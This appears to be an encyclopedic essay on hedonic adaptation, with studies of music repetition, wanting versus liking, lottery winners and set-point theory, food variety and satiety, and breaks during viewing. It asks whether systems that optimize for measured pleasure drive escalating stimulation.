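# Hedonic adaptation and escalating stimulation when liking is optimized

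## What optimizing for liking means and how liking fades

Hedonic adaptation is the weakening of a pleasant or unpleasant response to a lasting or repeated condition. For example, a new car pleases its owner less in its second year than in its first week. An optimizer is a person, firm, algorithm or AI system that repeatedly adjusts what it supplies to raise a measured quantity. When that quantity is liking, the pleasure a person feels while experiencing a stimulus, adaptation is a problem because supplying the stimulus can itself reduce liking.

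Imagine a music service that asks a listener to score every song and then plays whichever song has the highest score. The top song repeats immediately, and its score drops with each repeat. The service can then play the song louder, switch to another, or wait a week and try again. Playing it louder is escalation, an increase over time in the strength, amount or frequency of the stimulus. If the listener tires of the louder version too, the volume has to go up again. Does maximizing measured pleasure lead to escalation in general, or only under certain conditions? If it does, how closely does the result resemble addiction?

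In *Discovery Dynamics*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022) studied 125,000 users of a streaming service who had each played at least one of 124 newly released tracks 40 times within two months. They counted a play as a sign of interest if it lasted 30 seconds or more. Interest rose until about the twelfth play and then declined. For 30 classic rock albums, which most users probably knew already, it only declined. The changes were small. By the fitted equation, the chance of a play reaching 30 seconds was about 79% on the second play, slightly higher at the peak and about 75% on the fortieth. But people who play a track 40 times in two months are mostly fans, and the data exclude anyone who tired of it early.

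*Ex2Vec* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2023), a follow-up with 52,000 users, used a stricter test that required listeners to play more than 80% of the track. It found the same rise and fall among people who heard a song 17 times or more, but only a decline among those who heard it 5 to 16 times. The listeners also chose to leave longer gaps between plays in the later repeats.

Neither test measures pleasure directly. In *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, Madison and Schiölde (2017) instead asked participants to rate 40 unfamiliar instrumental pieces, each heard 28 times over about four weeks. Liking rose throughout, for simple and complex pieces alike. In the earlier experiments they reviewed, liking fell mainly when the music was synthetic, had a single melodic line, or was repeated within one session. Hearing a piece about once a day leaves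 plenty of time to recover, whereas the imaginary service runs into difficulty largely because it never pauses.

### Liking, wanting and learning

Skips, replays and ratings can conflict because reward has several parts. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) distinguishes liking, wanting (the motivational pull towards a stimulus) and learning (the associations that allow a cue to predict a reward). Wanting in this sense, also called incentive salience, differs from a considered wish. A smoker who intends to quit may still feel drawn to an open packet. People usually want what they like, and the evidence that wanting and liking can occur separately comes mostly from taste experiments in rats.

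Rats can't report how much they like a taste, so experimenters judge it from their facial reactions. Sweet tastes make human infants, apes and rats lick their lips or stick out their tongues rhythmically, and bitter tastes make them gape. Experimenters put the liquid straight into the animal's mouth and count these movements, so the animal doesn't have to seek out the liquid or choose to swallow it. To measure wanting, they record how hard an animal works for a reward when a cue for it appears, or how eagerly it approaches the cue itself.

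Researchers long thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, was the source of pleasure. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024), who hold that addiction is sensitized wanting, recount the experiments that changed their minds. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two reward-related brain regions never ate, drank or pursued anything voluntarily. Yet they showed the normal signs of liking when sugar water was put in their mouths. After the same rats were trained to dislike the sweet taste, they gaped at it in disgust, so their response was not a fixed reflex.

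Raising dopamine increases pursuit but, again, does not affect facial liking reactions. When experimenters injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into a rat's nucleus accumbens (a region deep in the forebrain), the animal worked much harder for sugar while a sugar cue was present, but its liking reactions to sugar did not increase. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, reports that these surges of effort faded within a minute or so of the cue's disappearance, although dopamine stayed high. An opioid drug doubles or triples liking reactions when it reaches certain spots of about a cubic millimetre, but a short distance away the same drug stimulates eating without increasing liking. Berridge infers that the brain's circuits for liking are small and fragile, while those for wanting are large and robust, which would make intense desire easier to produce than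 intense pleasure.

Learning is also separate from wanting. A lever that slides into the cage just before food arrives predicts the food equally well for every rat, but some rats rush to the lever and nibble it while others go to the food tray. Berridge also describes rats that had learned to shrink from a lever that signaled a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea. After drugs depleted their bodies of salt, the rats jumped on the lever and licked it the next time it appeared, before tasting the salt again. The lever now attracted them even though what they had learned about it hadn't changed.

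It is less certain how much of this applies to people, and to pleasures other than taste. Robinson and Berridge support the split between wanting and liking with the case of patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine but still give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes. They also cite cocaine users who kept pressing a button for a dose so low that they took it for a placebo. *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (2019) provides evidence against the split. In separate sessions, 27 healthy listeners took a drug that raises dopamine, a drug that blocks it, and a placebo. The first drug increased both their pleasure and their motivation, and the blocker reduced both. Dopamine may well contribute to liking, then, at least for songs.

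A different objection is that the split between wanting and liking may be rare in ordinary life. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats it as a departure from the norm that often requires artificial interference with dopamine, such as from stimulant drugs. Surveys offer some evidence against this view. In *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in “Liking” and “Wanting”*, File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022) surveyed 749 adults about four kinds of substance and ten activities, including gambling, shopping and social media. People with heavier use reported more wanting but not more liking. However, participants were responding to imagined scenes, and the study defined wanting as the willpower they would need to resist. A single survey also cannot show whether anyone's wanting grew over time.

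### What choices and hours measure

An optimizer rarely has data on facial expressions or brain activity. It relies on what people pick, how often they return and how long they stay, and these actions also depend on wanting. Researchers disagree about the same problem in animal experiments. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* reports that rats given dopamine-blocking drugs lick sugar water in shorter bursts, much as they do when the sugar is diluted, which looks like a loss of liking. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* counters that licking, intake and choice all depend on motivation as well as pleasure, because an animal has to approach a spout before it can lick.

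According to *Putting desire on a budget*, changes in dopamine don't alter which freely available foods rats prefer, but they do alter how much work the rats will do for the food they prefer. Choice may therefore be a fair guide to liking when it takes no effort, but a worse one when it does.

Wanting also predicts some online behaviours better than others. *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward* surveyed 411 social media users aged 18 to 30 about their urges to use the sites (wanting) and their enjoyment of them (liking). After accounting for enjoyment, wanting explained a further 12.9% of the variation in how often people checked the sites, but only 2.1% of the variation in daily hours. Liking predicted hours slightly better than wanting did. A firm that counts visits is therefore probably tracking wanting, while one that counts minutes is tracking a mixture of wanting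 and liking.

A platform that sincerely wants its users to be happy can still make them worse off if it measures happiness by session length. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. In the paper's model, each user has a reflective side, which would leave once the session stops being worthwhile, and an impulsive side, which after each item moves on to the next with some probability *p*. If *p* is zero, longer sessions mean happier users. If *p* is above zero, the platform will lengthen sessions by choosing content that raises *p* and record the change as an improvement, even though the extra items bring the reflective side nothing and use up time it valued for other things.

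### Six kinds of change under repetition

People say they have "got used to" something when quite different things have happened to them. The differences matter because they predict different remedies.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic adaptation | A pleasant or unpleasant response weakens while its cause lasts or repeats | The view from a new flat delights for a month and then goes unnoticed | Feeling drifts back although circumstances stay changed |
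| Habituation | The response to a repeated stimulus declines, and recovers after a rest or a change | A joke falls flat at the third telling and gets a laugh again next year | A pause or a substitute restores the response |
| Satiation | Liking falls for a short time for something just consumed | The fifth pancake is a chore | Appetite returns by itself, with no need for a bigger portion |
| Tolerance | It takes a larger dose to get the effect that a smaller one used to give | A coffee drinker needs two cups to feel as alert as one used to make her | The dose climbs if the person tries to keep the effect constant |
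| Sensitization | The response grows with repetition | A dripping tap is more maddening every night | Weaker stimuli come to provoke the full response |
| Withdrawal | An unpleasant state follows when an accustomed stimulus stops | A headache on the first morning without coffee | Stopping hurts, and starting again brings relief |

Adaptation is the broadest of these terms and refers to an outcome that several mechanisms could produce. Habituation is the most precisely described. Its standard definition, which *Habituation to pain* repeats, excludes any decline in response caused by tired muscles or sense organs. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) lists ten features of habituation, several of which bear directly on an optimizer. Responses to weak stimuli fade faster than responses to strong ones, and responses to very intense stimuli may show no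 visible decline. More frequent presentation speeds up the fading. An unrelated new stimulus can revive the response to the old one, but this effect weakens with repetition. After several rounds of fading and recovery, the response fades sooner.

Habituation and satiation look alike because both make an animal slow down during a session. Lloyd and colleagues separate them by changing the stimulus. If a rat starts working again for a slightly different food, it was not simply full. They also point to rats that press a lever just to switch on a light. Those rats lose interest during the session too, which fullness can't explain.

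Tolerance and withdrawal often appear together. Opponent-process theory, an older account of addiction that Robinson and Berridge dispute, explains both by a counter-reaction in the body that grows with each use, dulling pleasure while the drug is present and causing distress once it is gone. Sensitization can occur in the same person at the same time, so that wanting for the drug grows while liking for it shrinks. Sensitization can last for months or years after drug use ends, and the experiments that established it showed that intermittent dosing was important. Spacing out a stimulus may therefore help liking recover but, at least with drugs, may also help wanting grow.

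### What an optimizer can do about it

When the liking score drops, the obvious fix is a stronger stimulus, because responses to intense stimuli fade more slowly. This works badly against tolerance, where each increase creates the need for another. A new stimulus avoids that problem as long as new things remain available and novelty keeps its effect. A rest from the stimulus lowers the score now but raises it later, so a system that optimizes only for the next song will never choose it. Formal models of adaptation can calculate when waiting is worthwhile.

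The remaining two responses leave the stimulus alone. An optimizer can lower expectations, so that an ordinary song is a pleasant surprise. It can also change the person's baseline. Food tastes better to hungry people and warmth feels better to cold people, an effect Berridge discusses as alliesthesia. A supplier could exploit this effect by withholding the thing first. Withdrawal has the same effect without anyone planning it. Once stopping hurts, the old dose brings relief, and a rating taken at that moment may be high even though the person is worse off than before the first dose.

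Five questions make it possible to compare cases as unlike as a meal and a slot machine:

- Does liking fade with repetition? Where it holds steady, fading gives the optimizer no reason to escalate.
- Does wanting rise? Pursuit that grows while pleasure stays flat or falls is a more worrying sign than boredom.
- Does the dose rise, in strength, amount or frequency? People who tire of something often just take less of it.
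- Does novelty or rest restore the response? A full recovery points to habituation or satiation, and a poor one to tolerance or a shifted baseline.
- What is the optimizer really measuring? A rating given during the experience, a later choice, a count of visits and a total of minutes can each move in a different direction.

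## Lottery winners, widows and the unemployed: does happiness return to a set point?

In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell argued that people adapt to their circumstances much as the nose adapts to a smell. They described a "hedonic treadmill" on which people keep pursuing improvements that soon stop making them happier. Later researchers used "set point" for the level of happiness to which, in this view, a person returns after good or bad events. If the theory is right, a supplier can keep someone happier than usual only by making things better and better. This is the broadest argument that optimizing for liking leads to escalation.

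Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, trace the idea to Harry Helson's older adaptation-level theory of perception. Helson proposed that people judge a stimulus against a neutral point, a weighted geometric mean of similar stimuli they have experienced. Someone who has mostly lifted light boxes finds a medium one heavy, but after a week of lifting heavy boxes, their neutral point has risen and the medium box feels light. Brickman and Campbell applied this to pleasure. Anything above the neutral point is pleasant, but it also raises that point. They added that people compare themselves with others, so a pay rise may disappoint someone whose colleagues still earn more. They also accepted the theory's odd implication that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood".

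### The 1978 study

Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman tested the theory in *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978). They compared 22 major winners of the Illinois state lottery with 22 controls from the same areas and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the controls 3.82 and the accident victims 2.96. The difference between winners and controls was small enough to be due to chance. The winners also took less pleasure in everyday events such as eating breakfast or hearing a joke, rating them 3.33 to the controls' 3.82. A second study suggested that these differences were not explained by the kind of people who buy lottery tickets or by the interviewers' mention of the lottery.

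The study became famous in a distorted form. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026) quotes an influential 1984 review by the psychologist Ed Diener as saying that lottery winners are no happier than other people and quadriplegics no less happy. The claim about quadriplegics is wrong, and Diener later helped to correct it. In *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (2006), Diener, Lucas and Scollon calculated that the accident victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the controls. (A standard deviation, or SD, measures how widely people's scores are spread.) Most psychologists would call that a large gap. The victims did score above the middle of the scale, which surprised readers who expected misery, but they could still have been far less happy than before their accidents.

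Nobody had measured how happy the accident victims were before they were injured. Clark, Diener and colleagues point out in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* that the victims may have started out happier than average, since outgoing people, who tend to be happier, are more likely to do things that risk spinal injury.

The result for the winners is also weak, because 22 people are too few. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) converted it into an effect per $100,000, with a margin of error. For the average prize, $1.18 million in 2011 dollars, those figures are compatible with winners being anywhere from 0.4 SD less happy than the controls to 0.7 SD happier. The study of the 22 winners therefore could not rule out a benefit about as large as the harm of paralysis. Replication Index also objects that the prizes were too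 modest to change lives, but this is hard to reconcile with an average of over a million dollars.

### Following the same people for years

Much of the evidence on set points comes from a German panel study that asks the same people every year how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10, so researchers can compare their answers from before and after an event. These answers measure evaluated well-being, a judgment of one's life as a whole, which may differ from how one feels at the time.

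Marriage fits the hedonic treadmill best. *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2003) used 15 years of data on more than 24,000 people. On average, those who married became more satisfied for a short time and then drifted back to their earlier level, but some stayed well above or below it for years. Less satisfied people gained more from marrying. Diener and colleagues suggest this may be because they had less companionship to begin with.

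The fading has at least two other explanations. VoxEU's *Adaptation to life events* suggests that marriage may be more fun in the first few years, while couples still have things to say to each other. In that case, satisfaction fades because the stimulus weakens, not because people adapt to it. The second explanation is that many couples live together before they marry, so the baseline just before a wedding may already include much of the gain. *Mapping Life Satisfaction Over the First Years of Cohabitation Among Former Singles*, published in 2025, looked at single people in Germany and the UK who moved in with a new partner. Their satisfaction rose by up to 0.48 SD that year. It then slipped a little but stayed above its earlier level in the medium term, though not clearly for as long as three years.

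Widowhood hurts more and takes longer to recover from. Diener and colleagues estimated that even a nearly complete recovery takes about eight years.

Researchers using the same German panel disagree about whether people fully adapt to divorce. Diener and colleagues report a lasting loss of satisfaction. Clark and colleagues, who include Diener and Lucas, found complete adaptation. They compared each person only with the same person at other times, and estimated a separate effect for each year after the event and for "five or more years". They called adaptation complete if the last of these effects was indistinguishable from zero. By this test, people adapted completely to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and being laid off. But the data contained only 327 divorces among men and 352 among women, so the test could easily miss a modest lasting loss. Satisfaction also often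 changes before an event. If a couple is miserable for two years before divorcing, whether they "return to baseline" depends on which years count as the baseline.

Unemployment was the exception in that study. Men who lost a job often recovered, but those who remained out of work showed little sign of getting used to it. *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004) reported that some of the loss remained even after people found new jobs. Replication Index counters that this lasting loss disappears in studies with better controls, and that most of the damage comes from lost income. Because life events also tend to come in sequences and their effects can compound, Michael Krämer of the University of Zurich put many of them into one statistical model, as PsyPost's *Happiness and life events* reports. A study of job loss alone may attribute to it harm caused by a later event,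 such as a divorce.

The evidence on disability is the hardest to reconcile with a fixed set point. Diener and colleagues describe a study that followed people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Those with a certified disability of 100% fell 1.20 SD below their earlier satisfaction and recovered very little. Replication Index notes that many of them were older people whose health may have kept getting worse, which would hide any adaptation. It also cites a 2014 study of people with mobility disabilities, in which those born with the disability were more satisfied than those who acquired it later. The number of years people had lived with the disability mattered less than whether they were born with it. If adaptation depended only on time, the number of years should have mattered more.

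Few panel studies examine how people respond when the same event happens to them again. Luhmann and Eid (2009), in *Does it Really Feel the Same?*, found that satisfaction generally fell further with each new spell of unemployment. This is sensitization, the opposite of what the treadmill predicts. A second divorce, however, left people more satisfied than the first had. Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012), in *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, combined 188 publications covering 65,911 people and found that the differences between events did not depend on how desirable the events were, so there is no simple rule that good things fade and bad things last. Most events affected people's judgments of their lives more strongly and consistently than they affected people's feelings.

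### Swedish lottery winners

The split between judgments and feelings also appears in the best lottery study. Lindqvist and colleagues had Sweden's statistics agency survey lottery players in 2016, between 5 and 22 years after the draw, and 3,362 of them (69%) replied. The invitation letter did not mention lotteries. The researchers compared only players who had the same chance of winning each sum, such as scratch-card winners who went on a television show where a further draw set their prize, so luck alone decided who in each group won more. They published their analysis plan before they saw any answers.

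Each $100,000 of after-tax winnings raised life satisfaction by 0.037 SD, which is about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The estimated effects were 0.016 SD on happiness and 0.013 SD on a mental health index based on questions about feelings over the previous two weeks, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Satisfaction with personal finances rose most, by 0.067 SD, and seems to account for most of the gain in life satisfaction.

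The gain in life satisfaction was no smaller among people who had won longest ago, so they had not fully adapted after more than a decade. But nobody answered the survey within five years of winning, so it would have missed any early peak and decline. The gain is also small. The researchers estimate that $100,000 improves long-run well-being about as much as cutting 25 to 40 minutes from a daily commute.

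The happiness question begins "All things considered" and so asks partly for a judgment. This makes it less certain that money improves how people judge their lives but not how they feel. Answers to the question correlate at 0.86 with life satisfaction, so it is surprising that the two effects differ so much. The difference also narrows when the biggest prizes are left out.

The 1978 winners gained 0.014 SD in happiness per $100,000, almost the same as the Swedish estimate of 0.016. Brickman and his colleagues may therefore have been roughly right about happiness, though their sample was too small to show it. The Swedish data show that a windfall does change life satisfaction, which the 1978 study had not ruled out. Several lottery studies published between the two reported much larger gains in mental health, but their margins of error were at least seven times as wide.

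### Habituation, contrast and rising standards

Brickman and his colleagues expected a big win to disappoint for two reasons. Habituation would dull the new pleasures it bought, and contrast with the thrill of winning would make ordinary pleasures seem flat. An optimizer can respond to habituation by switching to something else, because habituation mainly reduces liking for whatever is repeated. Switching helps less with contrast, which reduces liking for everything weaker than the peak, including things the person has hardly tried. For example, a music service that plays one overwhelming song could lower listeners' ratings of the rest of its catalogue.

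Suppose someone has had nine evenings worth 10 units of pleasure each, followed by one worth 1,000. With equal weights, Helson's neutral point rises from 10 to about 16, and an ordinary evening now feels worse than neutral. After another 90 ordinary evenings the neutral point is back below 10.5, so the harm wears off. Luhmann and Intelisano also describe a rival account, Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, in which people judge an experience partly by where it lies between the worst and the best they have known, and partly by its rank, meaning how many past experiences were worse. A single peak hardly changes rank, but it keeps an ordinary evening at the bottom of the range for as long as the range includes that peak. If range matters most, an optimizer should avoid rare spectacular highs and keep most experiences close to the best the person has known.

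The evidence that contrast works this way over a lifetime is thin, and consists largely of the 22 winners' lower ratings of everyday pleasures such as breakfast. If contrast were a general law, the paralysed accident victims should have enjoyed small pleasures more than other people did, but they didn't. Instead they idealized their past, which did not make them happier in the present. In Sweden, the estimated effects of a win on happiness and mental health were slightly positive, so any loss of everyday pleasure did not outweigh the benefits. But the survey did not ask about individual everyday pleasures.

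Replication Index adds a third mechanism, rising aspirations. A phone bought in 2026 may work just as well in 2028, but by then its owner compares it with newer models. A rest from the phone might restore a habituated response, but it wouldn't lower the owner's standards. People are also poor at predicting their own adaptation. Odermatt and Stutzer (2017) compared people's forecasts, made soon after a major life event, with their actual satisfaction five years later. After widowhood, unemployment, disability and marriage, people's forecasts were wrong at least partly because they had not foreseen how they would adapt. An optimizer that asks people what would make them happy will therefore tend to overestimate how long the effect lasts.

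### What heritability implies

The other argument for a fixed set point comes from genetics. Diener and colleagues cite research in which identical twins raised apart were much more similar in well-being than fraternal twins raised apart. Headey (2007) cites David Lykken and Auke Tellegen, who concluded from twin data that heredity strongly influences a person's well-being over a lifetime.

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a particular population that is associated with genetic differences. It does not measure how much a change in circumstances could shift the trait in everyone. Height is highly heritable, yet whole populations have grown taller as their diets improved. Genes may also affect happiness by influencing people's circumstances. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a theory in which outgoing people experience more good events and anxious people more bad ones.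 Part of what looks like an inborn level of happiness could then come from how a person tends to live, and might change if that life changed.

Repeated surveys test the set point more directly. If people only fluctuated at random around a fixed level, their answers eight years apart should be about as similar as those two years apart. In the German panel, the correlation drops from 0.51 over two years to 0.37 over eight, which suggests that the underlying level drifts. Over 17 years, 24% of respondents changed significantly between the first five years and the last five. An Australian panel that Diener and colleagues analysed also asked about feelings. The correlation for pleasant feelings dropped from 0.37 over two years to 0.23 over eight, while the correlation for unpleasant feelings did not fall (0.44 and 0.48). A fixed set point therefore fits unpleasant feelings fairly well, but it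 is a poor fit for pleasant feelings, which are closest to liking.

Some researchers still defend the set point. In *A demonstration of set-points for subjective wellbeing*, Cummins, Li and colleagues analysed ten years of answers from 7,356 people and placed their set points between 71 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 100. However, their method repeatedly discards answers outside certain limits, which tends to leave a stable set of answers whether or not people have set points.

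Most current researchers accept a looser version of set-point theory. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* (2026) follows Diener and colleagues in treating set points as mostly positive, different from person to person and open to change. *Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics* (2026) distinguishes events that people had no part in causing, after which satisfaction usually recovers, from events such as job loss and divorce, which may shift it for longer. It also cites evidence that dissatisfied people are more likely to go through the latter kind of event. Some of the dissatisfaction seen after divorce and unemployment may therefore have preceded them.

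### Why yearly surveys miss single pleasures

Overall life satisfaction can return to its old level even when satisfaction with the thing that changed does not. Replication Index describes an experiment in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay that gave randomly chosen slum families prefabricated houses to replace their shacks of cardboard and tin. Their satisfaction with their housing rose and stayed higher, but a rise in their satisfaction with their quality of life disappeared within about 28 months. This is probably because people asked about life in general think of family, work and health, and no longer of the house. Looking only at answers to the general question would have suggested that the families had adapted to their houses.

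The panel surveys neither establish nor refute tolerance to a particular pleasure. A man who now needs three glasses of wine for the effect that one used to give him may report the same life satisfaction every year. His tolerance has grown, but the surveys record neither the dose nor the effect. Marriage, which the surveys do track, has no dose that people can increase to keep its pleasure constant. To test for tolerance, an experimenter has to present the same stimulus repeatedly, in known amounts, and ask how much the person likes it each time. That is impractical with marriage but easy with food, which people can tire of within minutes.

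## The same food again: satiety, boredom and variety

The best-known experiments on how people tire of a food grew out of research on monkeys. The Oxford neuroscientist Edmund Rolls and his colleagues were recording from cells in the hypothalamus, a brain region involved in hunger, when they noticed that the cells stopped responding to a food once a monkey had eaten its fill of it. The cells still responded to other foods, and the monkeys still accepted those foods.

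Barbara Rolls, Edmund Rolls and two colleagues then ran the test on people in *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man* (1981). They asked 32 students to taste eight foods, including chicken, walnuts, chocolate and tinned potatoes, and to rate each from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant). Each student then received one of the foods for lunch, more than anyone could finish, and ate until satisfied. Two minutes later the students rated all eight foods again. Their ratings had fallen by an average of 0.97 for the food they had eaten and 0.27 for the other seven. After 20 minutes the falls were 0.83 and 0.26. This extra loss of liking for the eaten food is called sensory-specific satiety. It appeared for every food except roast beef, though only four students ate each food, so the exception may mean little.

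In a second experiment, 24 students had either sausages or cheese on crackers for lunch. Liking for the eaten food fell by 1.06, while average liking for the other foods did not change. The students then received an unexpected second course. Those given the other food ate 2,937 kilojoules of it (about 700 kilocalories), and those given the same food again ate 1,394. The less a student's liking for a food had fallen, the more of it the student tended to eat.

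### More than a full stomach

Most of the drop in appeal in the first experiment was specific to the food the person had just eaten, whereas a full stomach should make all food less appealing. Fullness may explain the small drop for the uneaten foods. The drop for the eaten food also came too early for digestion to explain. *The time course of sensory specific satiety* found the largest fall two minutes after eating, with no further fall over the next hour as the body absorbed the food.

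The effect doesn't depend on calories either. According to *How flavour and appearance affect human feeding*, swallowing cyclamate, a calorie-free sweetener, reduced the pleasantness of sugar water nearly as much as swallowing glucose did. *Sensory-specific satiety is affected more by volume than by energy content* reports that doubling the volume of a liquid food increased the effect, but doubling its energy content did not. A stretched stomach could partly explain the volume result, so smell provides better evidence. *Olfactory Sensory-Specific Satiety in Humans* (Rolls and Rolls, 1997) found the same specific loss of pleasantness for odours, and *How the Sea Salt Chocolate Cookie Became a Thing* notes that it can occur without any tasting.

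All this looks like habituation, and it doesn't seem to require memory. *Sensory specific satiety* describes amnesic patients who showed the effect over several meals although they could not remember having just eaten. But Barbara Rolls, interviewed in *Barbara Rolls and Sensory Specific Satiety and Variety* (Hetherington, 2020), thinks habituation is only part of the explanation. In her research, patients with anorexia showed the largest falls in liking despite eating very little, while patients with bulimia showed unusually small falls despite eating as much as the comparison group. Beliefs about food may therefore matter as well as exposure to it.

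It is also unclear whether a mouthful of something else revives liking for the first food, as habituation would predict. The decline may instead be confined to that food, in which case switching dishes would give the eater something more enjoyable, but liking for the first food would recover only with time.

### How much more people eat when courses vary

If liking falls mainly for the food just eaten, people should eat more when the courses differ. *Effects of Food Quality, Quantity, and Variety on Intake* (Rolls, 1995) reviews experiments that tested this. Rolls, Rowe and Rolls (1982) changed one property of a food at a time in *How Sensory Properties of Foods Affect Human Feeding Behavior*.

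| What varied during the meal | Extra food eaten, compared with no variety |
|---|---|
| Four courses that differed greatly in taste and nutrients | 60% |
| Four sandwich fillings | 33% |
| Three yoghurts that differed in flavour, colour and texture | 20% |
| The flavour of cream cheese in sandwiches | 15% |
| The shape of pasta | 14% |
| The flavour of yoghurt alone | No clear increase |
| The colour of sugar-coated chocolates | No increase |

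In the pasta, cream cheese and chocolate experiments, the meal without variety was each person's favourite version, so people did not eat more of the varied meal just because it included something they liked better.

Smarties chocolates taste the same in every colour, but after 24 schoolchildren had eaten their fill of one colour, their rating of its taste fell by 45 millimetres on a 100-millimetre line, compared with 33 millimetres for the other colours. A second group of boys showed the same pattern. Fourteen of the first 24 children believed that the colours tasted different. The difference in colour alone thus made the children more bored with the colour they had eaten than with the others, but it did not make anyone eat more.

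Later research supports a smaller effect than the 60% that many papers still quote. *Effect of food variety on intake of a meal* (Embling, Pink and colleagues, 2021) combined 30 studies and found that variety raised intake by about 0.4 SD, with a margin of error from 0.26 to 0.55. The results differed widely, and neither the type of food nor the age, sex or weight of the eaters explained why. The studies also had a high risk of bias. *Variety and portion size combine to increase food intake* (2023) reports two randomized experiments in which women received either three bowls of their favourite dish or three different dishes. Variety added only 15 grams when the bowls came together and 30 grams when they came one after another. Raising the portion size from 450 to 600 grams added 57 and 51 grams, respectively.

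Fading pleasure may not explain all of the increase. *Effects of meal variety on expected satiation* points out that people often decide how much to eat before they start, and plan larger meals when the food is varied. But planning cannot explain the result for the students who received an unexpected second course.

An effect of variety on body weight over months is harder to show. *Savoring Satiety* reports that restricting dietary variety to help people lose weight had inconclusive results, and that most studies found normal sensory-specific satiety in people with obesity.

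### Songs, paintings and interrupted television

Pleasures other than eating also fade. Psychologists call this hedonic decline and attribute it to bodily feedback such as fullness, changes in perception such as habituation, and people's thoughts about how much they have already had. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) collects several measurements on 100-point scales. Enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between its tenth second and the end of its first minute. Enjoyment of a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings, and enjoyment of a sticker that students had chosen for themselves fell by 4.5 points in three days.

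People differ widely around these averages. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* (2022) found that enjoyment stays flat for some people, declines steadily for others and drops almost at once for still others. A person's pattern for one stimulus predicted their pattern for another, and when they would choose to return to it. An optimizer could therefore learn who tires quickly, and would have little reason to change anything for people who don't.

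Breaks can slow the decline. Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009), in *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, showed 87 students an episode of the sitcom *Taxi*, either as broadcast or with the advertisements cut out. The students then compared it with a similar show, *Happy Days*, on a scale from −5 (definitely prefer *Happy Days*) to +5 (definitely prefer *Taxi*). The average rating was 0.92 among students who saw the advertisements and −0.90 among those who didn't. Another 74 students, who only read a description of the experiment, predicted the opposite.

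To rule out the possibility that a dull advertisement makes a show look good by comparison, the researchers interrupted a cartoon with an advertisement that viewers liked at least as much. The interrupted cartoon still scored 5.38 on a seven-point scale, against 4.47 for the uninterrupted one. In another study, everyone saw the same two advertisements and the same three-minute film about ducks, but only half the viewers saw the advertisements during the film. Without breaks, enjoyment fell from 4.06 in the first half to 3.53 in the second, on a nine-point scale. With breaks, it fell from 4.14 to 3.94, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a further study without advertisements, people who watched half of a film about bison and half of one about deserts, and then the rest of each, rated the experience 5.20, while people who watched the films one after the other rated it 4.62.

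Breaks helped only where enjoyment would otherwise have faded. Viewers tended to tire of one Bollywood dance scene, and breaks raised its ratings from 3.41 to 5.35. A livelier scene held its appeal, and breaks made no clear difference to its ratings (5.38 without breaks and 5.15 with them). In an online sample, viewers aged 35 or younger preferred a cartoon with an advertisement in the middle, while older viewers preferred it without one. The researchers had expected older people to adapt more slowly, but the evidence for this age difference was weaker.

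*Combatting hedonic adaptation* (2015) describes an earlier study by Nelson and Meyvis in which people rated a three-minute massage more highly, and would pay more to repeat it, if it included a 20-second break. Breaks make unpleasant experiences worse. Maclean's reports in *Commercials make TV more enjoyable* that people who listened to a vacuum cleaner found it more unpleasant after a pause. This supports the idea that breaks undo adaptation, because a pause that only refreshed people should have made the noise easier to bear.

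In 2022 Loomas and colleagues reanalysed Nelson and colleagues' original data. They reproduced one result, but for another they got a test statistic of 2.45 instead of the published 2.43, which missed their strict criterion for a match. Their reanalysis checks the arithmetic but not whether new viewers would respond the same way. Several of the original results were also only barely statistically significant, and such results tend to replicate less often than stronger ones.

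If the effect is real, an optimizer that looks only one step ahead would miss it, like the music service that never rests a song. Asking viewers wouldn't reveal it either, because they expect breaks to spoil the show. Finding it would require comparing ratings of whole sessions with and without breaks.

### When liking rises first

Repetition can also make people like something more, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues describe, people saw pictures of invented products in various proportions, and each extra viewing raised a shape's attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain shrank to 0.03. Curmei and colleagues also cite a review of 200 studies of the effect, but many of these studies used stimuli that meant nothing to the participants,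 such as Japanese characters they could not read, so the results may not apply well to songs or films.

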